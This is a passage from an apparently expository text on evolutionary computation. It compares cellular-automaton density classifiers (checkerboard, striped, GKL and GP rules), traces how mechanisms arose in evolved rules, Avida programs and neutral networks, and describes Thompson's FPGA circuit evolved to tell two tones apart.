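Under the striped rule, white goes from W cells between the outer boundaries to 3W − B, a gain of 2W − B. This holds when W is between B/3 and B. Outside that range, one colour fills all the cells. Under the checkerboard rule, black gains B − W cells, which is zero when the regions are equally wide. If there are 14 black cells and 10 white ones, the checkerboard rule increases black to 18 cells, while the striped rule increases white to 16, turning a black majority into a white one.

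This also happens on whole rings. Crutchfield and colleagues show a starting row that is 52% black. The striped rule condenses it into one black region of 85 cells and one white region of 64. The black region would need to be more than twice as wide as the white one to take over the ring, so the ring turns white. The checkerboard rule classifies the same row correctly.

| Ring size | Checkerboard rule | Striped rule |
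|---|---|---|
| 149 cells | 0.775 | 0.766 |
| 599 cells | 0.740 | 0.687 |
| 999 cells | 0.728 | 0.641 |

At 149 cells the gap is small, about twice the spread between repeated measurements. It grows as the ring gets larger. Crutchfield and colleagues attribute the striped rule's lower scores to its unequal speeds.

Whether these two rules share a strategy depends on whether the description includes the signals' speeds. If it leaves them out, the strategy is the same, because both rules send two signals out from a boundary and eliminate the region whose far end a signal reaches first. A description that includes speeds shows that one rule tests whether B is greater than W and the other tests whether B is greater than 2W. This description is better for most purposes because it explains why one rule is worse.

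Two cellular automata can have the same particles and velocities and still perform differently. *Material Representations* (Rocha and Hordijk, 2005) gives DMC the same particle catalogue as the checkerboard rule, with the same velocities, but DMC scores 0.707 on 999 cells and the checkerboard rule scores 0.728. The shared catalogue is also symmetric between the two colours, since reflecting it and swapping its colours leaves it unchanged, yet DMC does much better on mostly white rows. That bias probably arises while the row is still condensing into domains, before the catalogue applies.

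### Two rules that look unrelated

Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin designed the GKL rule in 1978 while studying reliable computation, and others later found that it does well at density classification. *Density classification on infinite lattices and trees* (2011) defines it as a vote among three cells. A black cell takes the majority colour among itself and its first and third neighbours to the right. A white cell does the same with its first and third neighbours to the left.

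It is easier to compare GKL with the other rules in its mirror image, which amounts to two conditions:

- A white cell turns black if its first and third neighbours to the right are both black.
- A black cell turns white if its first and third neighbours to the left are both white.

All other cells stay as they are. Suppose a white region lies to the left of a black one. The last white cell has black cells one and three places to its right, so it turns black. The first black cell has white cells one and three places to its left, so it turns white. The boundary now contains an extra black cell and an extra white cell, and the same two conditions extend this into a checkerboard that grows by one cell per step on each side. Working through the other boundaries the same way gives the same six particles as the checkerboard rule, with the same velocities. Crutchfield and colleagues had noted that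 their best rule behaved very much like GKL.

The other rule, GP, came from genetic programming, which is related to the genetic algorithm but evolves programs instead of fixed-length strings. David Andre, Forrest Bennett and John Koza published the rule in 1996. On 149 cells it scores 0.822, against 0.815 for GKL.

GP's behaviour looks much more complicated. GKL has three domains: white, black and checkerboard. Rocha and Hordijk found at least ten in GP, including patterns that repeat every three or every six cells. A rule with d domains has d(d − 1) possible boundaries between different domains, counting white-to-black and black-to-white as two, so GKL has six and a rule with ten domains has 90. Rocha and Hordijk suggested that GP used its extra domains as intermediate memory states for different mixtures of black and white.

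Six years later, Rocha and a different co-author argued instead that the two rules are very similar and that most of GP's extra domains are probably redundant (Marques-Pita and Rocha 2011, *Schema Redescription in Cellular Automata*).

### Compressing the tables

Their method, *schema redescription*, shortens a rule table by removing whatever makes no difference to the output. It uses two symbols.

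The first is a *wildcard*, written #, which stands for a cell that may be either colour. In the mirrored GKL rule, 16 table entries turn a white cell black. They all have a 0 in the centre and a 1 at the first and third places to the right, and they cover every combination of the other four cells, so the single pattern # # # 0 1 # 1 can replace them. Each pattern has enough wildcards that changing any other cell to a wildcard would make it wrong. Engineers use the same procedure to simplify logic circuits.

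These are the patterns that change a cell's colour:

| Change | GKL (mirrored) | GP |
|---|---|---|
| White to black | # # # 0 1 # 1 | # # # 0 1 # 1 |
| | | # # 1 0 # # 1 |
| | | 1 # # 0 # # 1 |
| Black to white | 0 # 0 1 # # # | 0 # 0 1 # # # |
| | | 0 # # 1 0 # # |
| | | 0 # # 1 # # 0 |

The second symbol is a *position-free* mark. Cells with this mark may exchange values without affecting the output. GP's three white-to-black patterns all have a 1 at the far right of the neighbourhood and another 1 that can be in any of three places. With marks on those three places, a single pattern covers all three cases. Each rule then comes down to one condition for turning black:

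- **GKL:** the third cell to the right is black, and so is the first cell to the right.
- **GP:** the third cell to the right is black, and so is at least one of the first cell to the right, the first to the left and the third to the left.

The conditions for turning white are the same with the directions and colours reversed. GKL changes the centre cell in 32 of the 128 possible neighbourhoods. GP changes it in those 32 and in 24 others, which is why Marques-Pita and Rocha call GKL a special case of GP.

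The short conditions also explain where GP's domains come from. If the cells three places to the left and right of a cell are the same colour, that cell takes their colour under GP's conditions, whatever the colours of the cells in between. In a row that repeats every six cells, those two cells always match because they are six places apart. Every cell therefore copies the cell three places away, and the whole pattern shifts by three cells at each step without otherwise changing.

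Every pattern that repeats every six cells is therefore a domain of GP. There are 14 such patterns, counting shifted copies once and including solid white, solid black and patterns with a period of two or three. They include all ten domains in Rocha and Hordijk's list. GKL preserves only half of the 14. If every sixth cell is black and the rest are white, GKL turns the row white in one step, while under GP the black cells move three places at every step indefinitely.

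Marques-Pita and Rocha used this independence to argue that many of GP's domains are equivalent. They simulated GP with most cells marked as unknown. If every sixth cell is white, the cells midway between them must be white at the next step, whatever the unknown cells are. Different patterns can therefore occupy the same stretch of the row without affecting each other. In one space-time diagram, they also found two particles that collided and came out with the same velocities as before. The catalogue lists this as a collision that produces two new particles, but it seems to have no effect on what happens next.

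### Particles or local rules

These results started a dispute about which level of description should decide whether two automata are the same. Crutchfield and colleagues had turned to particles because they considered rule tables too low a level to explain the computation. Rocha and Hordijk agreed, writing that deriving domains and particles from the table is typically very hard, or even impossible.

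Marques-Pita and Rocha replied that a catalogue of recurring patterns can't replace an account of the local mechanism that produces them. They wrote that two rules may look different when "underneath it all there may be a very similar animal". They wanted to keep the particle description and connect it to the local mechanism. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe group had also co-written an earlier paper with them in the same line of work, *The Role of Conceptual Structure in Learning Cellular Automata* (Marques-Pita, Mitchell and Rocha, 2008).

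Domains can sometimes be derived easily from a table once it is in a compact form, as with GP. The Santa Fe argument is stronger for the computation itself. Neither of GKL's two conditions refers to the width of a region, so someone who knew only those conditions would have little reason to expect the wider region to win. To find that out, they would have to follow the boundaries between regions and see what happens when those boundaries meet, as in the particle analysis.

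Each criterion gives a different picture of the rules discussed so far:

| Pair | Particles | Velocities | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard rule and striped rule | Match after a colour swap | Differ | No reflection or colour swap turns one into the other |
| GKL and GP | GP has all of GKL's, and many more | Match for the shared particles | GP makes all 32 of GKL's changes and 24 others |
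| GKL and checkerboard rule | Match | Match | The checkerboard rule makes 29 of GKL's 32 changes and 28 others |

The local criterion gives only a partial answer for the first pair. The two tables can't be relabelled versions of each other, because relabelling the checkerboard rule would leave its velocities balanced, and the striped rule's velocities are unbalanced. We can't tell from this how much the tables have in common, and Marques-Pita and Rocha did not compress either of them.

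For GKL and GP, the two criteria conflict less than the sizes of the catalogues suggest. GP has the same white, black and checkerboard domains as GKL, and its conditions give the boundaries between them the same velocities. A particle analyst who started with those three domains would have found GKL's whole strategy inside GP. The remaining dispute is whether GP's other domains contribute anything.

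Marques-Pita and Rocha argue that GP's extra domains mostly don't matter, partly because the scores of GP and GKL differ by less than 0.01. This is weak evidence, since rules with different mechanisms can have similar scores. The same figures are more direct evidence when read as an ablation. Resetting GP's 24 extra entries removes the extra domains and turns it into GKL, which lowers the score from 0.822 to 0.815. An automaton can therefore do almost as well without the extra domains, although they might still affect many of GP's decisions when they are present.

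A better test would merge the domains that seem equivalent, build a particle-only model from the reduced set, and compare its score with GP's. *Evolving Memory*, Rocha's analysis of a rule evolved for a related task, sets a precedent by counting two patterns with different cells as one domain because they behave identically in every collision. If most of GP's domains merged in this way, its particle catalogue might look much like GKL's. Marques-Pita and Rocha proposed to identify redundant domains automatically in later work, but their 2011 evidence for redundancy is one diagram and the reasoning from the compressed table.

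The local criterion also has a problem, because being a special case is not an equivalence relation. GKL is a special case of GP, but not the reverse. A rule that never changed any cell would be a special case of every rule, yet useless for the task. Counting the entries where two tables differ avoids this problem but barely separates GP from the checkerboard rule. GKL's table differs from GP's in 24 entries and from the checkerboard rule's in 31, while two random tables would differ in about 64. GP stands out because its 24 extra changes fit into one short condition, which makes its similarity to GKL much clearer in the compressed description than in the raw tables.

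Compression also works less well on better rules. Marques-Pita and Rocha's earlier paper describes a rule that scores about 0.85 and needs twelve wildcard patterns for each direction of change, where GKL needs one. They also found that as scores rise, up to the record of 0.889, rules depend on more conditions, which specify more cells. These rules don't produce the large number of domains seen in GP, so the particle catalogue may well be the shorter description of them.

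## How new mechanisms arise during a run

Researchers can record every parent and child in a simulated population, which biologists can rarely do with living things. With this record, researchers can trace a finished mechanism back to the first appearance of each part and test what that part did at the time.

### The ancestry of the best density rule

Crutchfield and colleagues did this for the checkerboard rule, their best density classifier, which first appeared in generation 64 of its run. Six of its ancestors show the main changes:

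| Generation | Fitness | Test score | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.500 | Turns every row black |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.500 | Turns almost every row black, but a few very white rows white |
| 13 | 0.82 | 0.513 | Expands large white blocks |
| 17 | 0.92 | 0.595 | Usually compares the widths of regions, with a bias towards black |
| 18 | 0.98 | 0.691 | Usually compares widths, without that bias |
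| 33 | 0.97 | 0.735 | No longer expands white blocks |

As before, fitness comes from the easy rows used for selection, and the test score comes from the harder rows. Repeated measurements of fitness vary by about 0.02.

Up to generation 7, the best rules turned every row the same colour. Then a rule with mostly 0s in its table, which turned rows white, crossed with a rule with mostly 1s, which turned rows black. Their child took about the first two-fifths of its table from the white-making parent and the rest from the other. It still turned almost every row black, but it got some very white rows right, including one with only 11% black cells. This raised its fitness but not its test score, because almost no test row is that lopsided.

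On some rows, the generation-8 rule also produces a checkerboard, the pattern central to the mature strategy. When Crutchfield and colleagues flipped either or both of the two table entries that sustain it, the fitness stayed at 0.61 and the test score at 0.5, so the checkerboard was neutral when it first appeared.

It was still neutral in generation 13, even though the rule already contained a working version of the width comparison. Where a white region meets a black region on its right, this rule can form three kinds of boundary. One splits and starts a growing checkerboard, as in the mature rule. The other two help white blocks spread, and if either occurs anywhere, the whole ring turns white regardless of the checkerboards. At least one of these two occurred in 86 of 100 sampled random rows with a black majority, so the comparison could rarely affect the outcome.

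In generation 17 the figure was only 12%. Blocking the checkerboard reduced fitness from 0.92 to 0.86 and the test score from 0.595 to 0.54. With the checkerboard blocked, the rule still beat the generation-13 rule's test score of 0.513, so about a third of the improvement in test score between the two generations didn't depend on the checkerboard.

Crutchfield and colleagues call this an *exaptation*, a term they take from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba. They use it for a trait that has no adaptive value when it first appears but becomes useful later. The flipped entries are good evidence that the checkerboard fits this description, but they don't show that the search needed a checkerboard. The striped rule from another run reached a similar strategy without one. To find out whether the early checkerboard helped, someone would have to block it in generation 8 and rerun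 the search many times.

### A boundary that stopped moving

The generation-17 rule favours black because its β particle, the boundary with black on its left and white on its right, drifts right at one cell every three steps. Suppose a white region W cells wide lies to the left of a black region B cells wide. The γ particle crosses the white region while a β moves towards it, so the gap between them shrinks by 4/3 cells per step and the white region disappears after 3W/4 steps. The μ particle crosses the black region while the β at the far end moves away from it, so the gap shrinks by only 2/3 of a cell per step and the black region lasts 3B/2 steps. White therefore wins only if W is more than twice B. With 14 white cells and 10 black ones, the white region disappears at about step 10, while the black one would have lasted until step 15.

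In generation 18 the β particle stands still, which makes the comparison fair. The tables of the two rules differ in only three of their 128 entries, and two of those three are enough to stop the boundary. In generation 17 the cells around it go through a three-step cycle:

1. 11110000 becomes 11101000.
2. 11101000 becomes 11011000.
3. 11011000 becomes 11111000, which is the original boundary one cell further right.

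The two changed entries give new outputs for the neighbourhoods 1111010 and 1110100, both of which occur in 11101000. With the new outputs, that arrangement stays unchanged, so the cycle never gets past its first step.

Changing a couple of table entries can alter the speed of a particle that takes part in comparisons on almost every row, which helps to explain why fitness rose in jumps. Crutchfield and colleagues matched each big increase to a change in strategy or in the particles. Their particle-only model, described earlier, supports this reading for most of the lineage. For instance, it predicted a score of 0.601 for the generation-17 rule, and the measured score was 0.595.

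After generation 18, the rule could gain little more fitness on the easy rows, but its test score kept rising. It first improved because the rule stopped producing the two boundaries that spread white blocks, and then because the rule produced too much black on fewer of the mostly white rows. Mistakes on mostly white rows made up 62% of the generation-33 rule's errors and 43% of the final rule's. Between generations 18 and 33, the test score rose by 0.044, while the recorded fitness fell by 0.01, a change within the noise.

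### Programs that copy themselves

The density lineage is the history of one successful run. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) records the histories of many populations that started from the same ancestor. The populations evolved in Avida, a software platform for computer programs that copy themselves.

An Avida program is a loop of instructions drawn from a set of 26, and it runs on its own simulated processor. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. Copying sometimes replaces, inserts or deletes an instruction, with an average of 0.225 mutations per copy for a program of the ancestor's length. Each new program replaces its parent or a neighbour, so the population stays at 3,600.

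Avida has no step that ranks the programs and picks parents. A program leaves more descendants if it copies itself faster, either by using fewer steps or by earning a faster processor. It earns speed by reading in strings of 32 bits and putting out the correct result of a logic function. The only logic instruction is NAND, so a program has to build every other function from it. The reward doubles with each extra NAND operation that a function needs:

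| Functions of a and b | NANDs needed | Speed multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT; NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND; "a or not b" | 2 | 4 |
| OR; "a and not b" | 3 | 8 |
| NOR; exclusive-or | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

EQU, short for "equals", outputs a 1 wherever its two inputs agree and a 0 wherever they differ. A program can earn each reward only once in its life, and gets no reward if any of the 32 output bits is wrong. No single mutation of the ancestor produces even the easiest of these functions.

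Lenski and colleagues varied which functions earned a reward:

| Rewarded functions | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations with no reward for simpler functions had more chances to find EQU, because their programs stayed shorter and bred faster. They tried about 21 million genotypes each, compared with 12 million in the populations with all nine rewards. But selection did not preserve the pieces from which a program could build EQU. EQU evolved at least once under each of the 36 reward schemes that left out one or two simpler functions, so no particular piece was essential. The gap between 46% and 34% is small enough to be due to chance.

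Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding useful intermediate steps. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such steps, and that the experiment confirms this. Their reply is fair, but they chose which steps to reward, and the experiment can't show how often other problems have useful intermediate steps.

### Harmful steps on the way to EQU

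For one population, the researchers reconstructed the entire line of descent to the most common final program. EQU appeared at the 111th step, counting only generations in which a program differed from its parent. Of those 111 steps, 45 were beneficial, 48 neutral and 18 harmful.

Most of the harmful steps reduced fitness by less than 3% and may have survived because a beneficial mutation soon followed in the same program. Two reduced it by more than half. One of these, step 110, destroyed the program's ability to compute NAND. Only two programs ever had that genotype, and the next mutation in the line produced EQU. When Lenski and colleagues reversed step 110 in the first program that computed EQU, it could no longer do so, which showed that the harmful mutation was a necessary part of the new mechanism.

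The mutation just before the one that produced EQU was harmful in five of the 23 successful populations, and in three of those five, EQU depended on that harmful mutation. In 20 of the 23, the mutation that produced EQU itself destroyed at least one simpler function that the parent could perform.

### Finding the instructions that matter

Lenski and colleagues found a program's working parts by replacing its instructions one at a time with a blank instruction and recording which functions the program lost. The first EQU program in the population they examined most closely had 60 instructions, and blanking any one of 35 of them destroyed EQU. Simpler functions also depended on 22 of those 35. Eight of the 35 came unchanged from the original ancestor, and 26 of the other 27 were in place before any program in the line computed EQU.

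A single mutation produced EQU by completing a mechanism whose other parts already existed, many of them in use for something else. The checkerboard arose in much the same way, except that most of the parts in Avida had already been useful before the mechanism was complete.

Blanking one instruction at a time can miss some of the instructions a program uses. If either of two instructions can do a job, blanking one has no effect, so the test counts neither and its total is only a minimum. In one of the 23 populations, only 17 instructions seemed necessary, although the shortest EQU program the researchers could write by hand needed 19. The evolved program turned out to be partly redundant.

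The independently evolved programs differed a great deal:

| Feature of the first EQU program | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Total instructions | 49 | 356 |
| Instructions that EQU needed | 17 | 43 |
| Steps since the ancestor | 51 | 721 |
| Simpler functions its parent performed | 4 | 8 |

These figures compare the programs' sizes and histories. They show that the implementations differ, but not whether the strategies do. EQU, like exclusive-or, can be computed with several formulas, and two programs of very different lengths could use the same one. Finding out would require tracing the intermediate bit strings through each program to identify its logical steps.

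### Long waits and sudden improvements

Many evolutionary runs have long flat stretches that end in sudden gains. In the late 1990s Erik van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Mitchell developed a mathematical theory of this pattern. Crutchfield and van Nimwegen reviewed and extended it in *The Evolutionary Unfolding of Complexity* (1999). They call a flat stretch an *epoch* and the gain that ends it an *innovation*.

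An older explanation of why a population stops improving goes back to the geneticist Sewall Wright and treats fitness as height in a landscape. The population is stuck on a local peak and has to cross a valley of less fit genotypes to reach a higher peak. In the theory of epochs, a population at constant fitness keeps changing genetically. Neutral mutations carry its members through a large set of equally fit genotypes until one reaches, by chance, a *portal*, a genotype that opens the way to higher fitness.

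Crutchfield and van Nimwegen illustrate this with strings of 30 bits divided into three blocks of ten. A string's fitness is the number of blocks that are all 1s. Over a billion strings have fitness 0, about 3.14 million have fitness 1, 3,069 have fitness 2, and one has fitness 3. The search uses a population of 250 strings, no crossover, and a mutation probability of 0.005 per bit. In the run they show, the first string with fitness 1 appeared around generation 20, the first with fitness 2 around generation 60, and the perfect string around generation 170.

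A rough calculation explains the last wait. A string with fitness 2 has one unfinished block, which could be in any of 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 wrong states. Ten of those are one flip away from all 1s. If every wrong state is equally likely, about 1% of these strings are one flip short, and each of those has about a 0.004 chance of making that flip without damaging anything else. A population of 250 should therefore find the perfect string about once every hundred generations. The wait in this run was close to that, though another run could easily take half or twice as long.

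The average fitness during an epoch is easier to predict. If the best strings have fitness f, and that fitness depends on L particular bits, the average is about f(1 − μ)^L, where μ is the mutation probability per bit. At fitness 2, L is 20, so with μ = 0.005 the average is about 2 × 0.995²⁰, or 1.81. It stays there because selection replaces broken strings with copies of intact ones as fast as mutation breaks them.

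Epochs disappear if the population is large enough. When there are more strings than possible genotypes, the best genotype is probably present from the start and only has to spread. *Optimizing Epochal Evolutionary Search* explains that stasis occurs in a realistic population because the expected number of new, fitter strings in each generation is far below one.

The theory also accounts for runs that take different routes and stay on them. Crutchfield and van Nimwegen give a 15-bit example in which setting the first five bits to either 11111 or 00000 raises fitness. The next gain requires a certain pattern in bits 9 to 15 if the setting was 11111, or 111 in bits 8 to 10 if it was 00000. Switching routes means passing through less fit strings, so the population usually keeps whichever setting it finds first. They call this a *frozen accident*. The early specialisation in one colour that held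 back most of the density runs may be a similar case.

### Networks of equivalent genotypes

Drift can carry a population far only if single mutations connect the equivalent genotypes. Much of the evidence that they often do comes from RNA, a chain of four kinds of unit, written A, U, C and G. The chain is the genotype. It folds back on itself where matching units pair up, and the pattern of pairs, or *shape*, serves as the phenotype because it affects what the molecule can do. Standard methods can calculate the most stable shape of a given chain.

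In *Chance and Necessity in Evolution*, Schuster and Fontana describe many chains that fold into the same common shape. These chains form an equivalence class under the criterion "same shape", and single mutations link them into a *neutral network* that extends through the space of possible chains. A molecule can therefore change most of its chain while keeping its shape.

Schuster and Fontana compare this to a game on two boards. The player moves a piece on a genotype board, and a hidden machine translates each move to a phenotype board, where the player scores. Someone watching only the phenotype board may go for long periods thinking nothing is happening. Meanwhile the player is moving to new squares on the genotype board, and the set of phenotypes reachable in one move keeps changing.

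This process can be followed by hand in logic circuits. Raman and Wagner (2010), in *The evolvability of programmable hardware*, encode each gate by its two inputs and its type, which is OR, AND, XOR (exclusive-or), NAND or NOR. The encoding also lists which gates supply the circuit's outputs. A mutation changes one item in the encoding. A much smaller example than theirs is a circuit with two inputs, a and b, and two gates. The first gate can read only a and b, the second can also read the first gate's output, and either can supply the circuit's output.

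Suppose selection rewards a circuit for computing XOR. Its first gate computes a NAND b, but nothing uses the result. Its second gate computes a XOR b and supplies the output.

| Stage | First gate | Second gate (the output) | Other functions one mutation away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | a NAND b | a XOR b | OR, AND, NAND, NOR, always 0, "a or not b", "b or not a" |
| After a neutral mutation | b NAND b, which is NOT b | a XOR b | OR, AND, NAND, NOR, always 0, always 1, NOT b, EQU |
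| After one more mutation | NOT b | a XOR (NOT b), which is EQU | |

The first mutation rewires an input of the first gate, which is unused, from a to b. This changes neither the output nor the fitness, but it leaves EQU one mutation away. The second mutation connects the second gate to the first gate instead of to b. The output is then 1 exactly when a and NOT b differ, which is when a and b are equal.

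All 20 possible settings of the unused gate leave the output unchanged. In four of them, the gate computes NOT a or NOT b, which puts EQU one mutation away. If the unused gate drifted freely, the circuit would be in this position about a fifth of the time.

The order of the two mutations matters because only one order avoids a harmful step. If the second gate is rewired first, the circuit computes "b or not a", which agrees with XOR on only one of the four input pairs. Selection for XOR would probably eliminate that circuit before the other mutation occurred.

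The first two circuits in the table have the same outputs and the same strategy, since the unused gate affects neither. Their implementations differ, however, and only one can become an EQU circuit in a single step. A criterion that ignores unused parts works for explaining what a circuit does now, but it discards information about what the circuit can evolve into.

### Neutral networks in larger circuits

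Raman and Wagner's main circuits have 16 gates, four inputs and four outputs. There are about 10⁴⁵ such circuits, and about 10¹⁹ functions from four bits to four bits. They sampled 20 million circuits and studied 1,000 of the functions those circuits computed, mostly common ones.

Wherever the sample contained several circuits for one of these functions, a series of single mutations could turn each circuit into any of the others without changing the function on the way. Random walks of 2,000 such neutral steps, one for each function, ended with an average of 98% of the encoding's 52 items different from those of the starting circuit. Typically, more than half of a circuit's possible mutations were neutral.

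The functions within one mutation of the circuit changed quickly along these walks. In one example, after six neutral steps, over two-thirds of the functions near the circuit had not been near the starting circuit. Circuits for different functions could also be close together. The smallest distance found between a circuit that shifts its bits to the right and one that rotates them to the left was three mutations.

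The 98% figure exaggerates how different the circuits are as mechanisms. The distance counts mismatched items in the encoding, so it can be large for two circuits with the same gates and connections in different positions. It also counts changes to unused gates. Raman and Wagner checked that unused gates explain only part of the circuits' tolerance of mutations, but their distances don't distinguish a new strategy from a relabelling of the same parts or a change to irrelevant ones.

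Those irrelevant parts are still useful to evolution. Raman and Wagner argue that a circuit of the smallest possible size couldn't evolve, because it has no spare gates to vary. With only four gates, the same type of circuit can compute neither the shift nor the rotation.

### What the theory leaves open

The theory of epochs doesn't predict what the next innovation will be. Crutchfield and van Nimwegen specify in advance which settings are portals and what fitness each one gives, then calculate how a population moves between them. For the density task, nobody could have listed the portals and their fitnesses without first knowing about particles. Schuster and Fontana can predict more about RNA. They can say which classes of shape change should be sudden, but not when one will happen.

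Waiting times are hard to calculate even when the portals are known, because an innovation starts with one string, and its descendants remain related as they spread out. Crutchfield and van Nimwegen acknowledge that this contradicts their assumption, used in the estimate of a hundred generations above, that strings spread evenly over all the equivalent states. The discrepancy has little effect on the predicted fitness during an epoch, but it can substantially change the predicted wait.

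A run can also improve in ways other than drift. Three of the 23 first EQU programs depended on a mutation that was harmful when it appeared, so those populations crossed a fitness valley, though a narrow one. In the density lineage, the first gain came from crossover, which the theory does not cover. The gains in generations 13, 17 and 18 then followed so quickly that they left little time for long periods of neutral drift.

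Equivalent genotypes do not always form one connected network. *Robustness to Faults Promotes Evolvability* describes an exhaustive study of four-gate circuits in which each function had a single connected network, but the networks differed greatly in size and in how easily evolution could reach them. *Neutral space analysis for a Boolean network model* found that the Boolean networks that reproduce the same yeast cell cycle fall into separate groups, so drift by single mutations could not reach them all. Raman and Wagner warn that their results may depend on how they encoded the circuits.

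All of these models also assume that a genotype has one definite behaviour. *On the networked architecture of genotype spaces and its critical effects* (2018) points out that a genotype often has several phenotypes, depending on its environment. This happens in electronics too. Raman and Wagner, who simulated their circuits, note that a circuit evolved on one silicon chip may not work on another, even with an identical configuration.

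## Circuits evolved in physical hardware

A rule table fully determines what a cellular automaton will do, so the automaton gives the same result on any computer. A circuit on a real chip also depends on physical properties its genotype doesn't specify, such as how fast each gate switches, how much charge the wires hold and how warm the chip is. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson and Paul Layzell, at the University of Sussex, ran genetic algorithms that scored circuits on real electronics instead of in simulation. Any physical effect that raised the score could become part of the mechanism, whether or not anyone knew about it.

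### Telling two tones apart

Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes the first search to work directly on the configuration of a field-programmable gate array (FPGA). An FPGA is a chip of many small logic cells, and a computer can change what the cells do and how they connect by writing to the chip's memory. Thompson's chip, the Xilinx XC6216, had 64 rows of 64 cells, and the search used a 10 by 10 corner. Each cell exchanges signals with its four neighbours and can compute a function of those signals, pass some of them straight through, or do both. Each cell took 18 bits to configure, so the genotype was a string of 1,800 bits. No setting could damage the chip, so the search could try any string.

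The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock, or a capacitor that charges at a known rate, would have made this easy, but Thompson supplied neither. The circuit's cells respond within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the 1 kHz wave lasts a millisecond, over 100,000 times longer. Many people thought 100 such cells could not distinguish the two waves on their own.

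A clock makes gates wait until their inputs have settled, so engineers can treat every signal as a 0 or 1. This system has no clock, so each gate acts as a small amplifier whose output can take any voltage at any moment.

The population had 50 members. The fittest survived unchanged, and the other 49 had an average of 2.7 mutations each. To score a circuit, a computer loaded it onto the chip and played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, while an integrator added up the output voltage during each burst. If i is the integrator's reading for one burst, the fitness was:

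F = (1/10) × |k₁ × (sum of i over the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (sum of i over the 10 kHz bursts)|

Thompson adjusted the constants k₁ and k₂, which differ by less than 1%, so that a circuit that copied its input to its output would score zero. With equal constants, slight electrical differences between the tones gave copying circuits a small score, and the search got stuck on these circuits. Earlier attempts failed when the score depended only on whether the output was above or below the logic threshold.

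| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | A constant 5 volts for either tone |
| 220 | A copy of the input, with a high-frequency ripple |
| 650 | Mostly high for 1 kHz; still a copy of the input for 10 kHz |
| 1100 | Almost steady at 5 volts, but only for 1 kHz |
| 1400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with strange waveforms |
| 2800 | Low for 1 kHz; high for 10 kHz, with rapid glitches |
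| 3500 | Correct except for rare spikes |
| 4100 | Correct, with no visible spikes |

Between generations 1400 and 2800 the best circuits swapped which tone made the output high. The absolute value in the formula gives both versions the same score. At five seconds per circuit, the full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

### Finding the working cells

Thompson first traced every path through the cells and wires to the output. About half of the cells and wires were not on any of these paths.

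A program then searched for cells that the circuit could do without. It picked a cell at random, clamped its output to a constant 0 or 1, and measured the circuit's fitness with a longer test than the one used during the run. If the fitness fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the cell clamped while it tried others. Some cells in the top-left corner had effects too small for the program to detect one at a time, although clamping all of them together did noticeable harm. Thompson checked these cells by watching the oscilloscope for several minutes after each new clamp, looking for occasional spikes.

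The search left 32 cells that affected the circuit's performance. Thompson found that some of them had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet clamping them to a fixed value made the circuit perform worse.

### A circuit that is static while it measures

Layzell (1998), in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, wrote that nobody knew precisely how the circuit worked, and that circuits inside an FPGA are extremely hard to analyse because test equipment can't reach the individual elements. Thompson and Layzell published a much fuller analysis the following year.

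They began by treating the cells as if they were ordinary logic gates and redrawing the configuration as a logic diagram. It had three parts, which they called A, B and C. A and B contained feedback loops that a digital designer would forbid. They also contained many gates, such as AND and OR, in which one input can determine the output regardless of the other. An AND gate with one input at 0, for instance, always outputs 0. Whenever the circuit's input was high, a cascade of these gates broke every loop in A and B. Within 20 nanoseconds, all the gates in A and B should have reached fixed values and stayed there until the input went low again.

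Part C supplied the output. While B was static, C fed its output back to itself through an even number of inversions, with a delay of about 9 nanoseconds. Such a loop can hold either a 0 or a 1.

Next they tried single high pulses, because under the normal tones the output changed only immediately after the input fell from high to low. The short pulses lasted 50 microseconds, as in a 10 kHz square wave, and the long ones 500, as in a 1 kHz wave. One short pulse sent the output high and more short pulses left it there, while one long pulse sent it low. The output reached the right value within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse, and the length of the low periods made no difference, provided they lasted at least 200 nanoseconds. Nobody had selected for the ability to classify single pulses, since every test during the run used continuous tones.

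According to the logic diagram, the circuit comes to rest in the first 20 nanoseconds of a pulse and does nothing for the remaining 50 or 500 microseconds. Yet its response when the pulse ends depends on how long it has been at rest. The obvious explanation was that the diagram was wrong and some signal was still circulating, so Thompson and Layzell looked for one in several ways.

| Test | Result |
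|---|---|
| Measure the chip's power consumption, which rises when voltages change | It returned to its idle level during the pulse |
| Route internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time | No loop showed activity during a pulse, though some of the probes disturbed or stopped the circuit |
| Build a detector from two spare cells to catch very brief signals | It caught none in any loop |
| Simulate the logic with many different delays and stray capacitances | The simulated circuit came to rest within tens of nanoseconds, but never told the tones apart |
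| Rebuild the circuit from separate chips with similar relative delays | The copy showed no activity during a pulse, and did not work |

Both the logic diagram and the measurements on the FPGA indicate that the circuit is inactive during a pulse. The simulation and the rebuilt circuit had the same logic as the original and roughly the same delays, so their failure suggests that the original also depends on some other property of the FPGA itself.

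Thompson and Layzell then went back through the run to the first circuit that responded to frequency. Its output stayed low during a pulse, then oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on how long the pulse had been. The circuit's parent always oscillated at the lower frequency. Parent and child had identical logic diagrams. The mutations between them had changed things such as the source of an input that a cell didn't use.

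In the simulated circuits of the previous section, rewiring an unused input is neutral by definition. Here, such changes introduced the ability that the rest of the run built on. Two circuits can therefore count as the same when described as logic gates, even though only one of them can do the task.

### The explained and unexplained steps

The final circuit also has internal oscillations that depend on pulse length, in part A. Together with the other tests, they give this account:

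1. The input goes high. Parts A and B come to rest within about 20 nanoseconds, and C holds the previous output.
2. While the input stays high, something in the chip changes slowly.
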